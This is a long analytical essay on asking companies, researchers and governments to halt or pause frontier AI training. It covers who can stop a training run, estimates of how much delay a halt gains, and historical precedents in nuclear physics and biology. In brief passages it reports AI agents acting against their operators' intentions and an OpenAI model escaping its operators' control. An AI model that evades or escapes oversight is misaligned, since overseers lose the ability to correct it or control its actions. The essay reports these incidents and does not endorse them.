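# Asking national leaders or researchers to halt risky AI development: what such appeals achieve and what makes them hold

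## Who can halt a line of AI work, and what a halt can mean

An appeal to halt AI development asks a named person or body to stop or slow a line of work, and it relies on argument rather than force. The appeal might go to a foreign president or to a single engineer. A president can stop much of the work within their own country, and an engineer can stop their own part of it, but in both cases the work may continue elsewhere.

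Most appeals to halt risky AI development concern frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, but the training continued. By the autumn of 2026, according to the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for slower training, after incidents in which AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend.

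### One training run, from proposal to release

Suppose a frontier developer wants a more capable model. A research team proposes a design and a budget, and the company's leadership assigns the money and the chips. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Staff then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, test it for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and release it. Training at a scale well beyond the current frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by several researchers in Mint.

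A single researcher has very little control over a line of AI work. He or she can decline to work on a training run, warn colleagues, or resign. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, staff can report breaches, and in early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Staff can use these channels to warn people above them, who then decide what to do.

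A research lead, who runs a team and chooses its experiments, can do more. A lead can decline to put a run forward or argue that the safety tests are not ready. Losing a respected lead also embarrasses a company. When senior leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, one complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company responded with public reassurances, as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). But executives can appoint another lead, so a lead's refusal probably delays an approved run more often than it ends one.

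The chief executive, backed by the board, is the lowest-ranking person who can stop a training run with a single decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so a decision about safeguards can interrupt training. Leadership makes the final decision in both cases, as OpenAI confirmed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

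An earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was clearer about the board's authority, giving directors an explicit right to reverse leadership's decisions. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed this because it gave the board options other than firing the chief executive. Authority above the board is even less clear. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's commercial arm, and OpenAI decided to keep this arrangement after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials influenced who governs the company, but that is much less than having a say over a particular run.

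Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Under the April 2026 revision, an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request external review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers let the Trust examine and question the company's work, but the company still decides whether to stop training.

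Suppliers outside a developer can also limit its work. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML relies on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The researchers in Mint regard this as a chokepoint, and it is one for future training. If ASML stopped shipping, though, existing data centres would keep working, so ASML or Zeiss could constrain training runs in later years but do little about one in progress. A cloud company that rents out the data centre could in principle withdraw the machines mid-run, subject to any penalty in its contract with the developer.

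National governments can act faster than any supplier, at least against existing models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order did not itself require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear.

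The episode is good evidence about access to finished models but weaker evidence about training, which the directive did not address. The directive also had a narrow legal basis in export controls. Anthropic objected that a power to block unsafe deployments should rest on a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful US models before release, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went considerably further and asked for a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block training as well as deployment, as Diario TI reported in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

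A foreign president may hold comparable power, but only over the companies, people and equipment in his or her own jurisdiction. The Dutch government can keep an ASML machine from leaving the country, but it has no authority over the Texas facility where, according to a researcher Nautilus interviewed, OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra. Anyone planning to call a head of state therefore first needs to find out where the company, its staff and its chips are.

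### What the request can be

People who ask for AI work to "stop" can mean different things. A halt stops a defined line of work with no date for resuming it. A pause stops it for a stated time, or until a stated condition holds. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but development continues. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". An executive can agree to pacing and still refuse a pause, as Amodei does.

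The smallest request is for one person to refuse to do the work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and in September 2026 publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Geo News reported in *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, two weeks later.

A company can also delay a release. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably erased much of the company's lead of several months. Because the model already exists during such a delay, the company's own staff may keep using it, including for research into its successor, unless the company rules that out too.

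A pause in training takes effect before the more capable model exists. Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January. This delayed the start of a run rather than interrupting one. Critics also complain that outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when the work that justified the delay is finished. Anyone who asks for a pause would do well to ask in the same letter what will end it and who will judge whether that condition has been met.

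A company halt would stop all of a developer's work on more capable models, with no date for resuming. OpenAI came closest in September 2026, but it only paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The examples of a full halt are all promises. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In a post covered by NDTV Profit in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future.

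A national ban would bind every developer in a country, including those who never agreed to halt. For example, a statute could forbid anyone in the United States from training a model with more computing power than the largest existing model used. Neither of the two leading countries, the United States and China, has come close to such a ban, and both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus.

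An international agreement would extend the ban across borders, and the most concrete proposal of 2026 would do this by changing which chips are made. In October, more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Older chips would gradually leave service. People could keep using the AI they have, and the researchers argue in Mint that a state that wanted to cheat would have to disguise a huge number of machines for a long time. No government has adopted the plan.

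### What has to be true for the work to stop

However much it asks for, an appeal ends a line of work only if its recipient agrees and has the authority to stop the work, and nobody else continues it. People often confuse these conditions. For example, a letter may deeply move a reader who has no such authority.

Coxon was already willing to stop, but he could halt only his own work. Trump has a great deal of authority, but when the industry's leaders warned of the dangers in September 2026, he dismissed them as "negative forces", Geo News reported. OpenAI's leaders were willing and able to pause their own training that month. According to NDTV Profit, the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. It also said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

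Replacement happens when another person, company or state continues the work that was stopped. How soon it happens depends on the follower lag, the time by which one developer trails another in reaching the same capability. Whether anybody notices depends on verification, the checks outsiders use to confirm that a developer is keeping its promise. Channels TV reported that Anthropic considers this problem harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The hardwired pause proposal is more hopeful about the very largest runs, but concedes that someone training a small model on one computer may be impossible to detect.

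### Whether such appeals are worth making

Many observers expect appeals to fail because rivals will carry on. Geo News reported in September that none of the leading companies would risk easing off alone with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Scientific rivals have sometimes restrained themselves, as they did after the 1975 Asilomar conference on the new DNA technologies, but commercial rivals rarely do, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Anthropic took a similar view of its own situation in June. According to Fudan University's summary of the company's report, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so Anthropic wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together under rules that everyone could check. A promise to stop if others also stop is a conditional pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic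 accepted delays later in the year, so the claim that nobody will ease off alone looks too strong. Those delays lasted weeks or months, however, which is far short of a halt.

Others answer that no law or treaty arises until particular people are willing to propose and sign it, so the appeal has to come first. There is some evidence for this view. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks", and Trump suggested further controls on AI, as Semafor reported in *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. But an OpenAI model had also recently escaped its operators' control, so it is hard to tell what moved him, and he had only suggested the controls, not imposed them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,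 Part 2”*, applies similar reasoning to other countries. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the request is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was set on racing, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. An early pause could therefore be worthwhile even while rivals continue, provided that it helps persuade them to negotiate.

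A third group thinks a halt would be undesirable even if someone could arrange it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

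Not all of these reasons apply equally to every kind of pause. The fear of an authoritarian lead is a strong argument against a pause by one company or country, but a much weaker one against a pause that China has joined and outsiders can verify. Lost medicines and economic growth would count against either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, presses Amodei on this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants Amodei to say outright whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that the answer is no. He also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development was impossible, the one circumstance in which Amodei has promised to stop.

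## Whether one person's agreement would stop the work

When a chief executive agrees to halt, only that company's training runs end. The agreement delays the capability they were working towards until a rival develops it, which may be soon even if the company gives up a great deal. Anyone with a list of developers and guesses about when each would reach the capability can make a rough estimate of the delay.

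### The delay from one developer's agreement

Suppose that several developers are working towards a dangerous capability, such as an AI system that can attack a power grid without human help. They would reach it at times T1, T2, T3 and so on. If nobody stops, the capability arrives at the earliest of these times. An agreement takes one time off the list, or makes it later, and the delay is the difference this makes to the earliest time:

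delay = (earliest time after the agreement) − (earliest time before it)

Suppose developer A would reach the capability in month 12, B in month 14, C in month 15 and D in month 20.

| Who stops | Capability arrives in month | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 |
| A, for six weeks | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| A, for good | 14 | 2 |
| B, for good | 12 | 0 |
| A and B, for good | 15 | 3 |
| A, B and C, for good | 20 | 8 |

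If only A stops, a permanent halt gains just two weeks more than a six-week pause, because B arrives in month 14 either way. Someone who can reach only A's chief executive therefore loses little by asking for a two-month pause instead of a permanent halt, and the pause is much easier to agree to. A longer halt by A becomes valuable only if B and C also stop.

The value of an agreement also depends on who has already agreed. C's halt gains nothing if C stops alone or if only A has stopped, but it gains five months if A and B have both stopped. An appeal to C can therefore look pointless at the start of a campaign but become the most valuable one left once A and B have agreed.

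In practice nobody knows the dates, so the calculation must use averages. Suppose A is equally likely to succeed in month 9 or month 15, and the other dates stay the same. The capability then arrives in month 9 or month 14, which averages 11.5. If B halts, it arrives in month 9 or month 15, which averages 12. B's agreement now delays the capability by half a month on average, because A might otherwise finish after B.

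The formula also assumes that the halt doesn't affect the pace of the remaining developers. B might hire A's staff, rent its chips and win its customers, and so arrive in month 13, which would reduce the gain from two months to one. But B may have been relying on ideas that A published. If losing them delays B to month 16, C arrives first, in month 15, and the gain is three months. An estimate should include both possibilities.

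### How far behind the followers are

In November 2026, Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. If these rough figures also apply to a dangerous capability, a permanent halt by the leading American company would usually delay it by a few months at most, and a halt by every American company would usually delay it by no more than 6 to 12 months.

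Amodei gave these figures while defending a six-week delay as "substantial", and six weeks sounds longer when the lag is short. But he had given a similar estimate in January 2025, when he judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones 7 to 10 months older, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. The two estimates suggest a fairly steady gap, although both come from him.

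Lags between finished models are an imperfect guide to what a halt would gain. Followers can study a leader's product and learn that a method works. If the leader stopped before building the product, followers would have to find this out themselves and might take longer. Outsiders who look only at public releases can also underestimate how advanced the leader is. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026.

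How much time a halt by one company would gain also depends on how fast it and its rivals are improving. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's report covered only Anthropic. If rivals have sped up less, they are falling further behind and a halt by Anthropic would gain more time. If everyone has doubled their pace, a gap that used to take three months to close now takes six weeks.

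Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run shows how the formula applies to a real pause. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI. A six-week delay could gain at most six weeks, and only if every rival is at least six weeks behind. A longer delay could gain more, up to the nearest rival's lag. In either case the gain is probably smaller than the delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). There is some reason to think the delay is real. Tech Trenches doubts the dates but accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

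### One engineer in a staff of a thousand

The same method works for a single employee, with an extra step to estimate how much the company slows down. Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and its output grows as the square root of their number because people duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. Doubling the staff would then raise output by about 41%. If one person leaves, output falls by about 0.05%, to √(999/1,000) of its former level. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the company loses a little over four hours of progress.

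The square root is an assumption, but the answer does not depend much on it. If output were proportional to staff, the loss would be almost nine hours. How soon the company replaces the person matters more, since filling the post after three months cuts the loss to about one hour.

Larger groups have more effect. If 100 of the 1,000 left and nobody replaced them, a year's work would take about 20 days longer. If 500 left, it would take about five months longer. The world might gain less time than that, because another developer could finish first. If the 500 all worked for developer A and left at the start of its twelve-month project, A would finish in month 17, but B would still finish in month 14, so the world would gain two months. If they all worked for B, the world would gain no time, because A would still finish in month 12.

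Losing a rare specialist can delay the work far more than that person's one-thousandth share of the staff would suggest. Suppose only one person knows how to keep a large training run stable. Colleagues need six weeks to learn the job, and the schedule has two weeks to spare. If that person leaves, the run finishes four weeks late, about 150 times the delay from losing an ordinary researcher. This extra delay disappears once the company trains a deputy, which a well-run company would do anyway. The four weeks also affect when the capability first arrives only if the specialist works for the leading developer.

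These calculations assume that people do the research, but AI now does a growing share of it. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. However, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

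The four-hour delay from losing the engineer depends on how the company uses AI. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, losing one still reduces output by 0.05%, so the delay stays at about four hours, though each hour now holds back twice as much progress. If AI instead works independently and does as much as another 1,000 researchers, the engineer becomes one of 2,000 and the delay falls to about two hours. METR's findings suggest that the first case fits better at present, but METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. As that happens, persuading individual researchers to leave will slow a company less, and persuading the company to limit its own use of AI will slow it more. Anthropic has taken a small step of this sort and, according to Tech Trenches, now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models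 more capable.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI helps each researcher. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) reported in May that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff gave a figure of about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Outsiders also can't easily judge METR's own estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful before the report was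 published.

### Why several agreements are hard to collect

If one agreement gains only a few months, an appeal can seek several, but the chance of getting them all falls quickly with each one added. If four developers each have a 50% chance of agreeing, and decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. For an even chance that all four agree, each would have to be about 84% likely to agree.

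In the example of A, B, C and D, there is a 50% chance that A refuses, and then there is no delay, whatever the others do. There is a 25% chance that A agrees and B refuses, which delays the work by two months. The chance of a delay of eight months or more is only 12.5%, because A, B and C all have to agree.

Self-interest is one reason why somebody might refuse, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the problem would remain without it. They imagine a group of people who all care only about the common good, any of whom can launch a risky project. Each person estimates the project's value and makes some random error. Even if the project is harmful and most of them realise this, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough. If each of n people has a probability q of going ahead,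 the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which a project's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project to be good. The chance that somebody launches it is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten. This growing risk is the unilateralist's curse. The paper also describes a similar historical case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

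For AI, the argument implies that the last developer still working on a dangerous system may simply be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what to believe about a project if everyone else able to act has decided against it. In their calculation, each of four people able to act should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value to be above zero by at least one standard deviation of the usual error. An appeal to a chief executive could argue, without accusing anyone of greed, that three well-informed rivals' decision to stop is evidence about the risk.

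The argument will persuade only someone who wants to do what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that people who act from self-interest can also go wrong because what is good for them may be bad for everyone else. Companies with billions of dollars at stake are likely to face this problem as well as the curse, so the simple model probably understates the chance that one of them continues the work.

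The curse can also work in the opposite direction. When a plan needs everyone's consent, one person who is too pessimistic about it can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. An AI agreement drafted this way would fail if a single government misjudged it and refused to ratify. A treaty that takes effect once the few leading states have joined would avoid this, but it would leave other states free to continue development.

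All of these figures assume that people decide independently, but AI developers do not. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and react to the same incidents. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an incident that alarms the whole industry. If it happens, each of four developers has a 90% chance of agreeing to stop. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each developer is still 50% likely to agree overall, but the chance that all four agree is about 33%, compared with 6% if they decided independently.

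There is some evidence that decisions in the industry move together. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote in September 2026 that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to "become commonplace". The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for slower development, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay in November, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals within hours. However, companies give up much less by supporting slower development than by halting, so this is only weak evidence of whether they would stop together.

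One developer's agreement to stop may also make a rival more determined to continue, because the rival then has a better chance of being first. This can happen when each developer wants to win whatever the others do. If they are instead in an assurance game, in which each would rather stop if the others do, one developer's agreement makes the others' more likely.

### What happens after a leading scientist or a national leader dies

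Nobody has run an experiment to test what happens when AI developers lose their leading people. Economists have used deaths to study similar losses in other fields, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with how the work is going.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent academic life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. A program used keywords and the words in titles and abstracts to find articles similar to each scientist's recent papers, which produced 3,076 small subfields. The study measured how publication in these subfields changed after each death, compared with 31,142 subfields in which a similar scientist was still alive. It chose the comparison papers by journal and year, number of authors, citations and the eminent scientist's age.

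After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Other researchers published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of them were newcomers to the subfield, and their additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in the field he or she led, not because the star controlled money or journals. After the death, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

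This is a reason not to assume that AI research would slow down if its best-known researcher left. The researcher's own team may produce less while outsiders take up the subject and do better work on it. But the study measured articles, and a rise in articles does not show how soon a field would have reached a particular result. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the work. Frontier AI looks more like big science. A newcomer with a good idea cannot easily get hundreds of thousands of chips, so outsiders may be slower to take up the work. A researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, can also spend the following years persuading others to leave the field or working for a rival.

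Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied the same method to national leaders in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War. Growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which suggests that individual leaders affect it. Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where few institutions limit what a leader can do, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

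This supports the view that one head of government can change what happens in a whole country, which the study of scientists cannot show. It also suggests that an autocrat's agreement may change more than that of a president who needs a legislature and courts to go along. But economic growth depends on thousands of policies, and an order to stop a few companies from training AI models is much narrower. A democratic leader may be able to give such an order under existing law even with little influence over growth. The study also compares one leader with the next, so it is not evidence of whether a sitting leader would change course because somebody asked. And if policy changes when an autocrat dies, a halt that rests on that autocrat's personal promise may end then too.

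### Whether a small effect is worth having

A common objection is that a person who withdraws from AI work changes nothing, because somebody else will take the job. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and the project continued without him. A harsher version is that the work will continue at the same speed under someone who cares less about safety.

The basic objection is close to correct for one ordinary researcher at a company that is not in the lead, but it is too strong for other people. A leading company's chief executive might gain two months, and a specialist with no deputy might gain four weeks. Whether such periods matter depends partly on how much time is left. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. If he is right,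 two months would be a large part of the time remaining to prepare. METR was more cautious, saying that it saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion.

The worry that a less careful developer would take the lead is harder to answer, because it means that a delay can do harm. Suppose developer A would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and B, which is less careful, would have an 8% chance. If A halts, the world gains two months but B gets there first. The halt reduces the overall danger only if people use those two months to lower B's risk by more than three percentage points. Nobody can measure these risks this precisely, but the example shows why a request to the most careful developer should come with a plan for the developer that would take its place.

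Amodei gives a related reason for staying in the lead. He argues that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards safer practices, although he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is a reason for a careful company to think hard before it halts alone, but a much weaker reason for an individual engineer to stay, unless that engineer helps make the company careful.

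People who withdraw from capabilities work can also move to safety work. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. If 100 people moved from a capabilities staff of 1,000 to safety work, the delay under the square-root rule would be about 20 days in a year. A researcher who hopes to slow a company down may therefore do more good by asking for a transfer than by resigning, as long as the company does not refill the old post.

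A resignation can have more effect as a signal than as lost labour. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had said so. Amodei is reporting his own success as a recruiter, and adopting a rival's safety practice is a much smaller step than halting development. Still, companies that compete for the same few thousand people plausibly care why those people leave.

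An ordinary researcher's departure slows developer A by about four hours a year. If A halted, the world would gain two months, or about 1,460 hours. A public resignation with even a 1 in 300 chance of causing that halt would therefore be expected to gain more time as a signal than through the lost labour. Nobody knows whether the chance is that high, and Coxon's resignation did not lead Anthropic to halt.

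The same reasoning applies to a chief executive. A's halt alone gains two months. A halt by all three gains six months more, so if A's halt also created a 20% chance that B and C would both follow, it would gain another 1.2 months on average. A 20% chance that only B would follow would add just six days. A chief executive who is willing to stop should therefore try to persuade several rivals to stop together, and an appeal should ask for that attempt as well as the halt.

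## Asking a single researcher to stop

Scientists have been asking colleagues to give up dangerous work since before the first atomic bomb, and some have agreed. The older cases come from nuclear physics and biology, where enough time has passed to see both how the researcher responded and what happened to the work.

| Request | What the recipient stood to lose | Answer | What became of the work |
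|---|---|---|---|
| 1939: Leo Szilard, a physicist, asks Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a physicist in Paris, not to publish results on uranium | Credit for a major discovery | No | Joliot-Curie's team published six weeks later |
| 1971: Robert Pollack, a biologist, asks Paul Berg, a biochemist, not to put tumour-virus genes into gut bacteria | One experiment, and the chance to be first to clone a gene | No, then yes | Berg's laboratory dropped it; others cloned different DNA in 1973 |
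| 2018: several scientists advise He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, against editing human embryos | The fame of being first | He went ahead | A mother gave birth to edited twins that year |
| 2024: biologists urge one another to give up work towards mirror-image bacteria | A distant research goal | Yes | Several scientists gave up the goal |

Berg and the biologists of 2024 could agree to a halt and still keep most of their research, while Joliot-Curie and He Jiankui would each have given up the result they hoped to be first to announce.

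### Pollack's call to Berg

In June 1971 Pollack was teaching a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. One of the students, Janet Mertz, who worked for Berg at Stanford University, told the class that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022) write in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that nobody had tried this before and that Pollack feared it might give people cancer. He telephoned Berg and insisted that the experiment stop.

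The call did not persuade Berg. Years later he told Discover magazine that he had been annoyed and had told the caller to go to hell. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, however, he listened politely but saw no cause for alarm, because laboratory workers had handled SV40 for years and some early polio vaccine had contained it, both without apparent harm.

Berg changed his mind over roughly the next six months. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Mertz acted first. She had taken a university class that covered the social dangers of genetic engineering, and after Pollack's objection she told Berg she would not do the experiment. Berg consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had taken part in safety discussions about biological weapons, and suspended the work that winter. He later assured Pollack that his laboratory would not try to clone SV40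 in *E. coli*. Pollack's call probably worked less through what he said to Berg than through Mertz, a student who already had doubts, and Lederberg, a colleague whose judgement Berg trusted.

Berg gave up only one step of the work, which was to put combined SV40 and bacterial DNA into living cells. His colleague David Jackson had already joined the two in a test tube in October 1971, between the call and the suspension. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Pollack worried that laboratory workers might be at risk. He had some reason to worry. When Berg later had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign that they had already been exposed, although none reported falling ill.

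Other scientists soon continued with the general technique. By June 1972 Mertz had found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and had used it to make the molecules for her original experiment. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put them into bacteria, and she said she had destroyed them. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California adopted her method. In March 1973 they copied joined DNA inside bacteria. Mertz could perhaps have done this in the summer of 1972, so her restraint may have delayed gene cloning by roughly nine months.

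It did change which genes people cloned first. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, wanted to clone animal DNA and had watched Mertz abandon her project. He chose a frog gene partly because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns, and by October 1973 he, Cohen and Boyer had cloned it. Cohen and Boyer's bacteria were resistant to antibiotics, so their work had its own dangers, but none of these experiments used a tumour virus.

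Berg and Mertz lost out because of their caution. Berg learned of Morrow's experiment only after it had succeeded and was upset to have lost priority, while Cohen and Boyer received the patents. Yi concludes that the suspension inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Some scientists thought the caution was a mistake. At a meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would slow the search for cancer treatments, and that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives saved. If Berg had known in 1971 that agreeing would lose him priority, Pollack might have found him harder to convince.

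### Giving up mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either.

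Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of a few scientists trying to build a mirror cell. She gave up after discussing the dangers with specialists in fields such as immunology. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists, some of whom had also hoped to build mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work.

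This request was easy to accept. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody was about to be the first to build one, and they supported continued work on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs. Because nobody was close, it is too early to say how much time the decision gained. But few people had the skills to build such a cell, and some of them had now argued publicly against doing so.

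### Szilard, Rotblat and He Jiankui

Like Pollack, Szilard appealed privately to someone in his own field about particular results. Scientists had just learned that uranium atoms can split. If each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and a bomb might be possible. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to his fellow physicist Joliot-Curie that such bombs would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments, by which he plainly meant Nazi Germany's. He suggested that physicists might agree not to publish.

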